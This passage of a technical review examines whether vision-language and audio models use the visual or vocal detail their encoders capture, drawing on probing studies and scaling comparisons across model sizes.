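Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, tested what these values contain by using those of LLaVA-OneVision 7B for six tasks, most of which needed no training. To match a point across two pictures, for example, they looked for the most similar value vector in the second picture. The scores below use different scales, so they can only be compared within a row.

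| Task | Connector's output | Best image values | Original SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline an object after five examples | 24.2 | 26.2 | 27.3 |
| Outline an object shared by several pictures | 58.4 | 61.6 | 62.0 |
| Outline objects of a named class | 51.1 | 54.6 | 59.1 |
| Outline the object a phrase describes | 59.6 | 64.8 | 61.7 |
| Match parts of objects | 36.9 | 46.1 | 41.6 |
| Follow an object through a video | 57.4 | 65.8 | 59.8 |

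The best values beat the connector's output on every task, so the language model seems to have made the information easier to extract. But part of the advantage comes from selection, since Liu and colleagues chose the best result from all layers and attention heads, while the connector has only one output. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues likewise found that a language model can make up for some weaknesses in CLIP's vectors.

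The original SigLIP encoder, before any training with a language model, beat the connector's output on all six tasks and the best values on the first three. Some detail therefore became less accessible during multimodal training or in the connector. In *Grid2Matrix*, however, multimodal training raised the probe's accuracy on Qwen3-VL-8B's encoder from 57.9% to 72.3% at 48 × 48 cells, perhaps because the training included charts and tables.

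The values were most useful in the middle of the language model. Performance at outlining objects with them improved gradually up to layers 14 and 15, then fell steeply. Performance at matching improved in layers 7 to 10, then declined steadily. Liu and colleagues think the later layers shift to producing text.

Some stored vectors even reduce accuracy. In the early and late layers, certain image keys were almost the same for 1,000 different photographs. When the researchers stopped text tokens from attending to these keys in the last ten layers, the score on POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in the image, rose from 78.1 to 81.2. Blocking such keys in the early layers made performance considerably worse, so the model needs some of them.

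### How much of the art-style gap is real?

Liu and colleagues also compared the values with the model's answers question by question. In BLINK's art-style task, the model must identify which of two paintings matches a third in style. For 33.3% of the questions, the values pointed to the right painting but the model chose the wrong one.

This figure overstates how often the model missed something it had received, because with two options, values that contained nothing about style would still be right half the time. The model was wrong on 46.2% of the questions. The values were also wrong on 12.9% of all questions, which leaves 33.3% where the values were right and the model was wrong. If the values were right by luck about as often as they were wrong in these cases, luck accounts for roughly 13 of the 33.3 points. That leaves about 20% of the questions where the values really indicated the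 answer and the model failed to give it. Overall, the values were right on 81.1% of the questions and the model was right on 53.8%, which is close to guessing.

The same calculation gives different results on the other two tasks. When asked which of two pictures looked more like a third, the model was wrong on 20.7% of the questions, and the values were right on about 89% of those (18.5% of all questions). When asked to match parts of objects, the model was wrong on 64% of the questions, and the values were right on only about 12% of those (7.5% of all questions). This is less than the 25% expected from guessing, so the comparison gives no evidence of unused detail in part matching.

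### Answers that stay the same when the picture changes

Fu and colleagues found that their models chose the letters A to D in similar proportions with the real image and with a blank one. They compared the distributions of chosen and correct letters using the total variation distance, ½ Σ_k |p_k − t_k|, where p_k is the share of answers with letter k and t_k is the share of questions for which k is correct. On the task of matching points in the same scene, training the language model reduced the distance from 0.494 to 0.121, while training the connector reduced it only to 0.364. A small distance doesn't prove that a model perceives images better, because choosing letters at random would also produce roughly the right proportions.

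A language prior can also come from knowledge about the world. Bayes' rule shows how it competes with the picture. For two possible answers a and b,

p(a | x, q) / p(b | x, q) = [p(a | q) / p(b | q)] × [p(x | a, q) / p(x | b, q)].

The first factor on the right is the prior and the second is the evidence from the image x. If the prior favours "no pistol" by 999 to 1, the evidence has to favour "pistol" by more than 999 to 1 before the answer changes. A clear photograph would give an ideal observer evidence that strong. A model that extracts only weak evidence from it will keep answering "no pistol", even though the image has shifted the model's probabilities.

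Optical illusions are a good test of whether a language model uses visual detail, because its training data probably describes the famous ones. In one, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Lengthening one line makes "equal" the wrong answer, but a model that recognises the illusion may still give it. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) altered classic illusions in this way and found that many models kept the same answer. It concludes that high scores on the unaltered pictures often come from language priors or memorised patterns. To pass the test, a model should change its answer when, and only when, an edit changes the correct one.

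These results alone don't show that the language model is at fault, because the study also lists low resolution and tangled visual vectors as possible causes, along with strong priors. Zhou and colleagues' pictures of impossible animals are better evidence, because probes could often recover the altered count from inside the model that misreported it. Similar failures can make a monitor miss a hazard where hazards are rare, or make a judge approve a plausible description that doesn't match the picture. Peng and Nuchged describe a similar problem in audio models, which can represent a speaker's tone without reflecting it in their answers.

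### Was the language model ever taught the task?

Training a probe on labelled dog breeds teaches it to identify them, but the language model may never have learned to do so. In that case, the probe's success shows that the vectors contain information about the breed, but not that the language model should have been able to name it.

Readouts that need no training avoid this problem. Fu and colleagues used them for five of their six tasks, and Liu and colleagues used them for most of theirs. But they still depend on researchers knowing which vectors to compare and how, which is also a kind of instruction.

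Shuffled labels, which Chandhok and colleagues used, only check that a probe's score comes from the vectors. Yoshida and colleagues did not run this control, though their diagrams without the target shape rule out one kind of shortcut. The control can change a conclusion, as *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* shows. It reports a probe's score m as

max(0, (m − b) / (1 − b)),

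where b is the score with shuffled labels or the rate of guessing, whichever is higher. On a task about the symmetry of silhouettes and another about connected colours, most encoders scored close to zero. The probes averaged the patches, so the detail may have survived in their layout, but these results give no support to the claim that it reached the language model.

Even a probe's perfect score against shuffled labels would not show that the language model had a chance to learn the task. The fairest comparison gives the language model the same kind of training as the probe while the encoder stays frozen. Fu et al. and Yoshida et al. both did this, and the language model improved. *DepthLM* also found that ordinary training on text answers, with only a few labelled points per image, was enough for strong depth estimates without a new output network. The objection is therefore often right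 that the language model leaves detail unused because it wasn't trained on the task, but the detail was available to it.

Insufficient training isn't the whole explanation, because some interventions help without further training. Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, used attention in the deep layers to find the regions of a picture that contained the evidence, then highlighted them by masking. This consistently improved accuracy in models from the LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families. These models could already make better use of the picture than their original answers showed.

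Training also has limits. After training on diagrams, Qwen3-VL-8B's language model still gave the wrong direction for 29% of arrows, and training the encoder as well reduced that only to 27%. On paths that pass through another shape, training the language model alone raised accuracy from 55.9% to 59.1%, while training both parts raised it to 68.0%. The encoder's output therefore seems to have been part of the problem for these paths.

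## Does a larger language model perceive better?

Larger language models perceive better up to a point. When researchers shrink the language model below about 8 billion parameters, the multimodal model built on it gets much worse at locating objects, comparing pictures and reading text. Above that size, the gains on visual tasks are smaller and less consistent, and the comparisons that reach several hundred billion parameters change the training as well as the size.

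No language model can restore detail that was lost before reaching it, but a larger model might use more of the detail it receives than a smaller one would.

### Separating perception from reasoning

A larger language model can raise a benchmark score without improving perception, because it knows more and reasons better. Subtracting the blind score, which the model gets without seeing the image, doesn't remove the gains from reasoning better about the details it does perceive.

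Suppose a model perceives the facts it needs in a share P of the pictures and answers the rest as if it were blind. Its accuracy with images is then

A_image = P × A_text + (1 − P) × A_blind,

where A_text is its accuracy when it receives the same facts in words. Solving for P gives

P = (A_image − A_blind) / (A_text − A_blind).

The numbers in this table are invented.

| Language model | Blind | With the image | With the facts in words | P |
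|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 30% | 45% | 60% | 0.5 |
| Larger | 30% | 55% | 80% | 0.5 |

The image adds 25 points for the larger model and 15 for the smaller one, although both perceive the necessary facts in half of the pictures. The formula is a simplification, because real models often perceive some of the facts and miss others. Still, it shows that a growing gap between the blind score and the score with images does not prove better perception.

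### Shrinking the language model

The best evidence that a language model's size affects perception comes from small models. In *Downscaling Intelligence*, Endo and Yeung-Levy (2025) joined the SigLIP encoder to Qwen3 language models with 8, 4, 1.7 and 0.6 billion parameters and trained all four combinations on the same images and questions. From the largest to the smallest, performance fell by 48% on locating the object that a phrase describes and by 38% on judging which pictures look alike, but only modestly on science questions and general questions about photographs.

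All four models had trained on every task in the comparison, so missing examples can't fully explain why the smaller models were less accurate, though they may explain why LLaVA-1.5 can't name dog breeds. Shrinking the language model usually reduced accuracy more on tasks that depended more on the images. ImageNet, which asks what a photograph shows, was an exception. The 8-billion-parameter model could answer hardly any of its questions without the images, but even the smallest model did very well with them. The task is simple, and it made up a large part of the training data.

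To separate perception from reasoning, Endo and Yeung-Levy then split the work between two models. A multimodal model described the parts of the picture relevant to the question, and a text-only model answered from the description. Shrinking only the describing model from 8 to 0.6 billion parameters lowered scores by 15 points on the kinds of question it had trained on and by 7 points on MMStar, a benchmark outside its training. Shrinking only the answering model lowered scores by about as much. Mathematics was the only area where the size of the describing model made little difference.

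This test measures both how well a model perceives a picture and how well it describes it. On questions about book covers, the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 41.1% when it answered directly, and the 1.7-billion-parameter version scored 73.4%. When each only described the covers and the same 4-billion-parameter model answered from the descriptions, the scores were 71.8% and 79.4%. The smallest model had evidently extracted far more from the covers than its direct answers showed. On questions about text in everyday photographs, it scored 71.3% directly but 50.7% through its descriptions, which must have left out text that it could use.

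Further training on 950,000 captions narrowed the gap between model sizes, so part of the loss seems to come from too little training in describing images. Endo and Yeung-Levy suspect that training on varied questions requires a model to learn many separate ways of extracting visual information, and that a small language model can learn fewer of them.

### Did the encoder stay the same?

Endo and Yeung-Levy call the visual representations "fixed" across their models, but their recipe first trains the connector and then adjusts all parameters. If that includes the encoder, each language model was paired with a different version of SigLIP by the end of training. Training signals reach the encoder through the language model, so an encoder trained with a weak language model may learn to preserve less visual information. Part of the measured loss in perception would then occur in the encoder,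 and probing the four encoders after training would show how much.

They also ran the two-model test on two other families, which they describe as using the same encoder at every size. Accuracy on MMStar fell by 5.3 points when the describing model shrank from 12 to 4 billion parameters in Gemma 3, and by 4.3 points from 8 to 2 billion in InternVL2.5. In their own models it fell by 3.3 points from 8 to 1.7 billion. If the encoders are identical at each size, changes in the encoder can't explain the whole effect, though the developers may still have trained the sizes differently in other ways.

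### Reading text and charts

The size of the language model also seems to matter for reading text in images. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained language models of five sizes, from 340 million to 13 billion parameters, from scratch on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. They then joined each model to the same kind of encoder and gave it the same training on images. For reading text and charts in images, the size of the language model mattered far more than the amount of text it had trained on. On tasks such as counting objects and judging spatial layout, the largest models gained most from training on more text, while the smaller ones levelled off early.

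A larger language model could read text in images better without extracting any more information from the image. It predicts words more accurately, so it can complete a smudged word from the words around it. Such guesses raise scores on a benchmark of ordinary text, but they fail on unusual spellings such as "cirto".

Other experiments by Han and colleagues suggest that perception depends more on the encoder and the image training. When they removed perception examples from the image training, scores on text, charts and general questions fell most. They also trained language models on increasing shares of text about code, mathematics and science. Scores on visual tasks that require reasoning improved in nearly the same way with three encoders, while the trend on perception tasks varied by encoder.

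A language model's training text can affect perception even when the model's size stays the same, which complicates comparisons between model families. Han and colleagues trained 16 language models with 3 billion parameters, each on one kind of text, and tested whether they could identify the objects in a picture. The model trained on varied web pages did best, especially on small and medium objects. However, "small" meant anything up to 30% of the picture, so the test is weak evidence about an object such as a pistol that covers 1%.

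### Larger language models behind one frozen encoder

Lee and colleagues trained only the connectors, which ruled out changes in the encoder. The table shows the accuracy of four Qwen3 language models before and after the final stage of that training, which used maths problems shown as pictures. Guessing yields 12.2% on MMMU-Pro and 41.9% on the six single-image BLINK tasks.

| Parameters | MMMU-Pro, before | MMMU-Pro, after | BLINK, before | BLINK, after |
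|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 26.5% | 31.9% | 43.4% | 44.4% |
| 8 billion | 35.6% | 41.3% | 49.6% | 47.0% |
| 14 billion | 44.5% | 45.3% | 49.4% | 49.8% |
| 32 billion | 44.4% | 43.4% | 49.9% | 52.6% |

On MMMU-Pro, accuracy after the final stage rose by 13.4 points from 4 to 14 billion parameters and then levelled off. The small drop at 32 billion is within the margin of error. According to Lee and colleagues, the blind scores stayed flat across these four sizes, so the rise depended on the images. However, MMMU-Pro contains university-level questions, so the larger models may have reasoned better about the same visual details.

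MMMU-Pro also seems to require little fine detail. In a later test, Lee and colleagues gave the images to GLM-5.3, a newer language model with the same type of connector. Turning every image grey changed its accuracy from 62.9% to 63.8%, and moderate noise made no clear difference either.

BLINK is a better test of perception. After the final stage, the smallest model scored 2.5 points above guessing and the largest scored 10.7. With 793 questions, each score has a margin of error of about 3.5 points. Chance could explain the individual steps of less than three points, but not the total rise of 8.2 points.

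In the scores before the final stage, however, almost all the improvement came between 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the three larger models were within half a point of each other. So it's unclear whether perception keeps improving up to 32 billion parameters or levels off at about 8 billion.

### Is there a ceiling?

Lee and colleagues attached the same encoder to two much larger language models, GLM-5.2 with 743 billion parameters and Nemotron-3-Ultra with 550 billion. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

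| Benchmark | GLM-5.2, blind | GLM-5.2, images | Nemotron, blind | Nemotron, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 63.6% | 71.4% | 60.9% | 67.3% |
| MMMU-Pro | 42.3% | 56.8% | 39.7% | 56.9% |
| BLINK, one image | 41.7% | 50.9% | 41.2% | 56.6% |
| BLINK, several images | 37.8% | 39.6% | 38.1% | 46.9% |

The two models scored almost the same on MMMU-Pro, and Lee and colleagues conclude that the task limits the scores, not the language model. The other results are hard to reconcile with this conclusion. Although Nemotron is the smaller model, it led on BLINK by 5.7 points on single-image questions and 7.3 points on multi-image questions.

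Nemotron's real lead on single images may be larger, because it gave no readable answer in 16.8% of cases and the scoring program chose one at random. If those random choices were right 41.9% of the time, Nemotron answered about 59.6% of the remaining questions correctly. GLM-5.2 gave no readable answer in at most 3% of cases. On questions with several images, however, 44.5% of GLM-5.2's responses and 30.0% of Nemotron's had no readable answer, so that comparison partly measures whether a model finishes its answer.

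GLM-5.3's score is further evidence against a ceiling near 57%. The model used the same encoder and training recipe as GLM-5.2 and scored 62.9% on MMMU-Pro with the original images and 41.9% without any. Different generation settings may explain some of its six-point lead over GLM-5.2. But the two models score almost the same without images, so the lead depends on the images in some way.

The results don't show a firm ceiling, or that hundreds of billions of extra parameters improve perception. On the single-image BLINK tasks, Qwen3-32B scored 52.6%, slightly more than GLM-5.2, which has 23 times as many parameters. On the task of comparing how much light two surfaces reflect, Qwen3-32B scored 41.0% and GLM-5.2 scored 28.4%.

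GLM-5.2 beat Qwen3-14B by 11.5 points on MMMU-Pro, but much of that lead may come from knowledge. GLM-5.2 scored 42.3% without images, while Qwen3-4B scored 31.9% with them. The score without images was flat across the Qwen3 models. If it was no higher than 31.9%, GLM-5.2 led Qwen3-14B by at least 10.4 points without images, almost as much as with them. Lee and colleagues caution that the two largest models had different training and do not isolate the effect of size.

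In their closest comparison between a large and a very large language model, the larger one had a modest advantage. They gave Qwen3-32B the same extra connector training on nine visual skills as the larger GLM-5.2. The average score on the corresponding BLINK tasks rose from 38.0% to 49.4% with Qwen3-32B and from 39.0% to 54.8% with GLM-5.2.

More than half of the final difference came from two tasks. GLM-5.2 led by 12.2 points on matching the same part of two objects and by 16.9 points on matching parts with the same function. Knowledge about objects could help with both, because parts that do the same job can look different. The lead on matching by function is doubtful, since Qwen3-32B scored 2.1 points higher than GLM-5.2 on held-out examples of that skill. GLM-5.2 led by only 2.9 points on finding the same point in two photographs, which depends less on knowledge.

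### Comparing released models

Developers usually release a model in several sizes, and three studies from 2026 compare these sizes. Such comparisons are easy to run, but models of different sizes may also differ in their encoder, training data and fine-tuning.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark *Visual Room 2.0* from 2,100 questions about 350 Reddit images. Half the questions test perception, such as naming colours, objects and text, and half test what they call cognition, such as recognising sarcasm or working out causes. As Qwen3-VL's size increased from 2 to 32 billion parameters, its score rose from 0.80 to 0.84 on perception and from 0.65 to 0.75 on cognition. They conclude that size mainly helps cognition.

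The contrast is weaker if we compare the proportional drop in errors. Perception errors fell by a fifth, from 20% to 16%, and cognition errors fell by two sevenths, from 35% to 25%. The smallest model also got most of the perception questions right, which left little room for a larger model to show that it is better at small or faint details.

*KidVis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests models with 500 questions that involve tracing tangled lines, reading clocks and assembling jigsaws. Three children aged six and seven averaged 95.3 out of 100, GPT-5 scored 67.3, and every open model scored below 40.

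| Family | Scores by number of parameters |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 34.3 (4 billion), 38.6 (8 billion), 36.3 (30 billion) |
| InternVL3.5 | 31.7 (4 billion), 30.3 (8 billion), 34.1 (14 billion), 33.8 (38 billion) |
| LLaVA-Next | 23.8 (8 billion), 30.1 (72 billion), 29.8 (110 billion) |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 29.4 (7 billion), 33.6 (72 billion) |

Wang and colleagues conclude that adding parameters does not reliably improve basic perception and may even weaken it. They suggest that a more powerful language model reasons too much about simple visual tasks and makes up plausible details. But the scores don't establish a decline. With 500 questions, a score near 35 has a margin of error of about four points, and Qwen3-VL's score fell by less than that between 8 and 30 billion parameters. The larger of those two models is also probably a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 3 billion parameters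 per token, fewer than the smaller one. In all four model families, the largest model scored two to six points higher than the smallest, so the results fit a weak benefit from size at least as well as no benefit.

### When the smaller model wins

In *On the Limits of Scale*, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) searched for inverse scaling, in which a larger model does worse than a smaller one from the same family. They gave 19 models from four families 29,386 questions each and compared every pair within a family on each type of question. They counted a comparison as inverse scaling if the smaller model got at least five more questions of that type right than the larger one.

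They found 375 such cases among 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6%. Chance will produce some cases in so many comparisons, and only 16 remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. The larger model was ahead in 74.8% of the comparisons, and 2,478 of its leads passed the equivalent test. Reversals were rarest between models that differed most in size. When Saxena and colleagues compared only the smallest and largest members of three families, the smaller model led by five or more questions in just 9 of 666 comparisons.

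Reversals occurred in 14.4% of comparisons on BLINK, a much higher share than on the other benchmarks, such as MMMU at 2.3%. On BLINK's jigsaw task, Qwen3-VL scored 84.0% with 4 billion parameters and 60.0% in its 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts version. Mixture-of-experts models don't explain all the reversals, since 193 of the 375 involved none. About a quarter of the reversals remained when both models in a comparison were asked to reason step by step.

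The effect of size on overall BLINK scores varies widely between model families. Gemma 3 rose from 43.6% at 4 billion parameters to 53.7% at 12 billion and 57.4% at 27 billion. Qwen3-VL scored 66.4% at 4 billion and 66.7% at 32 billion. Molmo 2 fell from 63.5% at 4 billion to 59.3% at 8 billion.

A larger model may not make a better monitor. On 100 questions about driving scenes, Qwen3-VL scored 19 points higher with 2 billion parameters than with 235 billion. The 30-billion-parameter version correctly answered 23 questions that the largest version got wrong, and it missed none that the largest got right. If the largest version only perceived the scenes slightly less well, we would expect it to do better on a few questions by chance. It seems more likely that it answers this type of question differently, though Saxena and colleagues did not isolate the cause.

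### Why the studies disagree

The studies' results conflict less once we account for the different model sizes they cover. The large losses that Endo and Yeung-Levy report come from shrinking a model to 0.6 billion parameters, a size that most of the other comparisons don't include. When they stopped at 1.7 billion, the loss on MMStar was 3.3 points, similar to the four-point difference between models of 2 and 32 billion parameters in *Visual Room 2.0*.

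| Comparison | Parameters | What changed besides size | Effect of size on perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endo and Yeung-Levy | 0.6–8 billion | Probably the encoder, through joint training | Large at the bottom of the range |
| Han and colleagues | 0.34–13 billion | Little | Clear for text and charts |
| Lee and colleagues, Qwen3 | 4–32 billion | A new connector for each size | 8.2 points on BLINK |
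| Lee and colleagues, largest models | 550 and 743 billion | Model family, training and scoring | Unclear |
| Wang and colleagues | 4–110 billion | Possibly the encoder and the data | 2 to 6 points |
| Saxena and colleagues | 1–241 billion | Possibly the encoder and the data | Usually positive, with many reversals on BLINK |

The measured effect of language model size also depends on the task. The smallest language models can name common objects almost as well as larger ones, but they do much worse at locating objects or judging fine similarity. Size will therefore look unimportant on a benchmark made up mostly of questions about what a picture shows, but it will look important on one that requires university-level knowledge, even if perception stays the same.

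The benefit of a larger language model may also depend on whether it is trained on images. A frozen language model has to interpret the connector's output with skills it learned from text. In joint training, a larger model has more capacity to learn new visual skills, so we might expect size to help more. The evidence is mixed. From 4 billion parameters to about 30 billion, Gemma 3 gained 13.8 points on BLINK and Qwen3-VL gained 0.3, although both families trained extensively on images. Lee and colleagues' frozen Qwen3 models gained 8.2 points on a smaller set of BLINK tasks. The differences between families are larger than any difference we could attribute to freezing.

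### An experiment that would settle the question

Saxena and colleagues call for a study that trains models of several sizes under one fully released recipe. To test perception in particular, researchers could pair one frozen encoder with each of five or six language models that were trained on the same text and range from about 1 billion to several hundred billion parameters. They would train a new connector for each language model on the same images and repeat every run with several random seeds. In a second version, they would also train the language models but keep the encoder frozen. Comparing the two versions would show whether size helps only when the language model can learn from images.

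The test pictures should be edited pairs that differ in one detail, such as a pistol on a kitchen table, with the detail at several sizes. Each model would answer a simple question about that detail without the picture, with the picture, and with a sentence stating whether the detail is present. These three scores give P for each model. With 5,000 independent pairs, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 1.4 points, small enough to detect the differences of nearly three points that could not be confirmed with BLINK.

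Probes on the outputs of the encoder and each connector would help explain the result. Suppose the probes can detect the pistol at every size of language model. If P rises with size, the larger models use more of the information they receive. If P stays low, increasing the size does not solve the problem of unused information. When the pistol is so small that shrinking the photograph has erased it, P should stay near zero at every size. If P rises anyway, the researchers should suspect that the editing left other traces in the pictures.

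## Do audio models hear tone of voice but ignore it?

Audio models often receive a speaker's tone of voice but don't reflect it in their answers. In two studies from 2026, simple probes could usually detect tone in the encoder, the connector and the language model, but the answers reflected only part of it. Most of the evidence comes from acted speech and covers anger and sadness better than fear. There is little evidence on danger sounds such as screams and gunshots.

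### What a transcript leaves out

In *Robust Speech Emotion Recognition under Tone-Word Conflict*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) made 378 synthetic recordings in which the voice conveys a different emotion from the words. In one, someone announces during a fire, "The emergency exit is blocked." The wording is neutral, but the voice is panicked. In another, someone furious at being trapped says a sarcastic "Well done." A plain transcript omits the panic and the fury, as well as whispers, sobs and background sounds.

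Many audio models use an encoder from Whisper, a speech recognition system, or one derived from it. Whisper learned to predict the transcript w of a recording x piece by piece, by reducing the loss

L = −Σ_i log p(w_i | w_1, …, w_{i−1}, x).

A sentence has the same correct transcript whether someone says it calmly or in panic. Training on transcripts therefore allows the encoder to drop tone but doesn't force it to, just as training on captions that omit which way a dog faces allows an image encoder to drop that detail. Tone even helps transcription a little, since a rising pitch can show whether a sentence needs a question mark or a full stop.

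Whisper's encoder preserves a good deal of tone. In *Heard but Not Heeded*, Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026) used recordings of four speakers saying the same sentences in seven styles: default, enunciated, confused, happy, sad, laughing and whispering. They trained linear probes to identify the style and tested them on a speaker left out of training. Accuracy rose from 50% at Whisper's first layer to 83% at layer 24 and was 82% at the last, compared with 14% for guessing. The vectors for different styles were about 99% alike at the last layer on a measure of overall similarity, so someone using that measure alone would have concluded that the style was gone. They report no untrained control, and the 50% at the first layer suggests that some styles are easy to recognise from simple features of the sound.

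### From the encoder to the answer

Peng and Nuchged traced tone of voice through Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, Audio-Flamingo-3, DeSTA2.5-Audio and Phi-4-multimodal. The first three have Whisper-style encoders. So that the words wouldn't reveal the tone, they used recordings of the same or nearly the same sentences spoken in different ways. One set, IViE, has 430 recordings of sentences such as "He is on the lilo", spoken as a statement or a question. In the other two main sets, CREMA-D and VESUS, actors speak each sentence in a happy, sad, angry or neutral voice. Both original collections also include fear, but Peng and Nuchged left it out, so their results don't cover the emotion that matters most for detecting people in danger.

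They first probed the encoder and connector. In the three Whisper-style models, probes on the connector's output identified the emotion 69% to 92% of the time, 28 to 35 percentage points above the same probes on untrained copies of the models. The probes told questions from statements 71% to 81% of the time, 19 to 26 points above the untrained copies.

Phi-4 also kept the difference between questions and statements (79%) but did badly on emotion. On VESUS, an untrained copy of its encoder did better. On CREMA-D, probe accuracy peaked at 84% in the middle of the encoder, then fell to 76% at the last layer and 54% after the connector, six points below the untrained copy.

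Peng and Nuchged's CREMA-D results don't fit well with their conclusion that Phi-4 loses information about emotion before the connector. A linear probe inside Phi-4's language model extracted 0.93 of the roughly two bits needed to identify the emotion. By the data-processing inequality, the connector must have passed on at least that much. The probe after the connector, which averaged the vectors over time, evidently missed some of it.

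Peng and Nuchged then applied the logit lens at the position where the answer begins. At each layer, they compared the scores of words such as "question" and "statement" and measured how well the difference separated the recordings. They excluded DeSTA2.5-Audio on CREMA-D because the model had trained on that set, which left eleven combinations of model and recordings. In eight of them, the correct category was readable in the late layers, with an AUC of 0.81 to 1.00. The exceptions were Phi-4 on both emotion sets and Qwen2.5-Omni on VESUS. The evidence is weaker for questions than for emotions. In three of the four models, a linear probe extracted only 0.23 to 0.41 bits out of a possible one, and for Audio-Flamingo-3 the margin of error includes zero.

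The last step was to test how much of the tone reaches the answer. Each model answered from the transcript alone, from the audio, and from the transcript with a written cue such as "(with anger)". Peng and Nuchged then calculated

recovery = (audio − transcript) / (written cue − transcript).

On ESD, another emotion dataset, Audio-Flamingo-3 labelled 20.7% of the emotions correctly from the transcript, 68.0% from the audio and 99.1% with the written cue. The audio raised accuracy by 47.3 points over the transcript and the written cue raised it by 78.4, so recovery was 60%. The table shows recovery on the three main datasets.

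| Model | Question or statement (IViE) | Emotion (CREMA-D) | Emotion (VESUS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 36% | 48% | 24% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 31% | 23% | 16% |
| Audio-Flamingo-3 | 30% | 92% | 43% |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 0% | excluded | 59% |

In seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset where the lens could read the category, the model did much worse with the spoken cue than with the written one. Only Audio-Flamingo-3 on CREMA-D came close. The most extreme failure was DeSTA2.5-Audio's on questions. A linear probe perfectly separated its internal states for questions and statements, but the model answered "statement" for every recording. The model may be strongly biased towards one answer, which moving the threshold might fix.

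The written cue is a demanding comparison because it names the emotion, while a recording can be ambiguous. The probes better indicate how much emotional information was available to the model. On VESUS, a linear probe extracted 1.55 of a possible two bits from a late layer of Audio-Flamingo-3, but the model labelled only 57% of the emotions correctly. Like the probes for dog breeds, this one had an advantage because it was trained on labelled examples.

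### Editing the internal state

To test whether the language model responds to this signal, Peng and Nuchged edited its state at the answer position, in the layer where the lens worked best. For anger, they subtracted the average state for neutral recordings from the average state for angry ones. They then added a multiple of this difference d to the state h of each new recording:

h ← h + αd.

The edit made the intended answer more likely in all 18 combinations of model and contrast. Qwen2.5-Omni labelled 36.6% of the angry recordings in CREMA-D "angry" without the edit, 75.9% at α = 1 and 100% at α = 2.

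Peng and Nuchged call this recovery "directional" because the edit pushes every recording towards the same answer. A strong enough edit also made the model label some neutral recordings as angry. A model that labelled every recording angry would score 100% on this measure too, so the edit doesn't make the model better at telling angry recordings from neutral ones. The edit was also likely to have some effect because it comes late in the model, where the scores for the answer words often already differ.

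Their second intervention, activation patching, is more informative. They copied the state from one recording into another with the same or nearly the same words but the opposite tone. In Qwen2.5-Omni, copying from an angry recording multiplied the odds of "angry" over "neutral" by about 29, and copying from a neutral one divided them by about as much. Copying the state at the first layer had almost no effect. The late state therefore carries the tone of a particular recording in a form that can change the answer, which is evidence that the lens result is more than a correlation.

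### One sentence in seven styles

Koduru and colleagues compared Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni and Chroma, a spoken dialogue model that can clone voices. They asked each model to briefly describe the speaker's tone, then sorted the replies into categories by keyword. Random guessing among the seven styles would be correct 14.3% of the time.

| | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni | Chroma |
|---|---|---|---|
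| Probe, late encoder | 82.0% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| Probe, after the connector | 78.5% | 81.3% | no separate connector |
| Probe, last layer | 78.7% | 73.6% | 59.5% |
| Answers, all styles | 19.7% | 53.7% | 22.6% |
| Answers, whispering | 1.2% | 93.9% | 14.8% |
| Answers, laughing | 17.4% | 85.1% | 51.2% |
| Answers, sad | 3.8% | 30.4% | 1.7% |

Qwen2-Audio is the clearest case of unused information. A probe could still identify the style from its last layer 78.7% of the time, but the model's own answers were only about five points better than guessing. Qwen2.5-Omni gave much better answers, even though style was slightly harder to read from its last layer.

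The scoring exaggerates the gap between probes and answers. The probes classified speech into seven styles they had been trained on, while the models could describe the tone in any words. Qwen2.5-Omni sometimes called a sad voice "sleepy", which counted as an error although it fits a slow, quiet voice. Open-ended wording can't explain Qwen2-Audio's result on whispering, because the prompt listed "whispering" as a possible answer.

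To measure whether a model's answers follow the words or the voice, Koduru and colleagues define a content-leakage ratio. Let t be the tone that the model names, x the sentence and e the speaking style. Normalised mutual information (NMI) is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when each fully determines the other. The ratio is

NMI(t, x) / [NMI(t, x) + NMI(t, e)].

A ratio near 1 means the answers depend on the sentence, and a ratio near 0 means they depend on the style. The ratio is 0.2335 / (0.2335 + 0.0056) = 0.977 for Qwen2-Audio, 0.844 for Chroma, and 0.272 for Qwen2.5-Omni. A low ratio doesn't mean the answers are right, because a model that consistently mistook sadness for sleepiness would also score low.

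The ratio is biased upwards because the recordings contain far more distinct sentences than styles. When Koduru and colleagues grouped the sentences into seven clusters, the ratio fell to 0.787 for Qwen2-Audio, 0.318 for Chroma and 0.020 for Qwen2.5-Omni. The order stayed the same, but Chroma, which they call content-driven, dropped well below one half. These values may be too low, since clusters based on shared vocabulary can put cheerful and angry sentences together. Only the contrast between the two Qwen models is clear in both versions of the ratio.

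When "Go to hell!" was spoken in seven styles, including whispering and laughing, Chroma labelled every version "angry". Qwen2-Audio answered "angry" or "disgusted" for six of the seven. Qwen2.5-Omni, the best of the three models, labelled the whispered version "whispering" and the sad one "sad", but it labelled the laughing one "disgusted". That error matters because a moderator would want to distinguish a joke between friends from a whispered threat.

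Koduru and colleagues attribute the difference between the Qwen models to their training. Qwen2-Audio learned to produce only text, while Qwen2.5-Omni also learned to produce speech, which rewards it for preserving how speech sounds. This is plausible, but the models also differ in their connectors and language models, and perhaps in their training data. Chroma also learned to produce speech, but it recognised only 14.8% of the whispers. Qwen2.5-Omni's advantage is largest for styles that sound very different from normal speech. On acted emotions, Peng and Nuchged found that it recovered less than half of the effect of a written cue.

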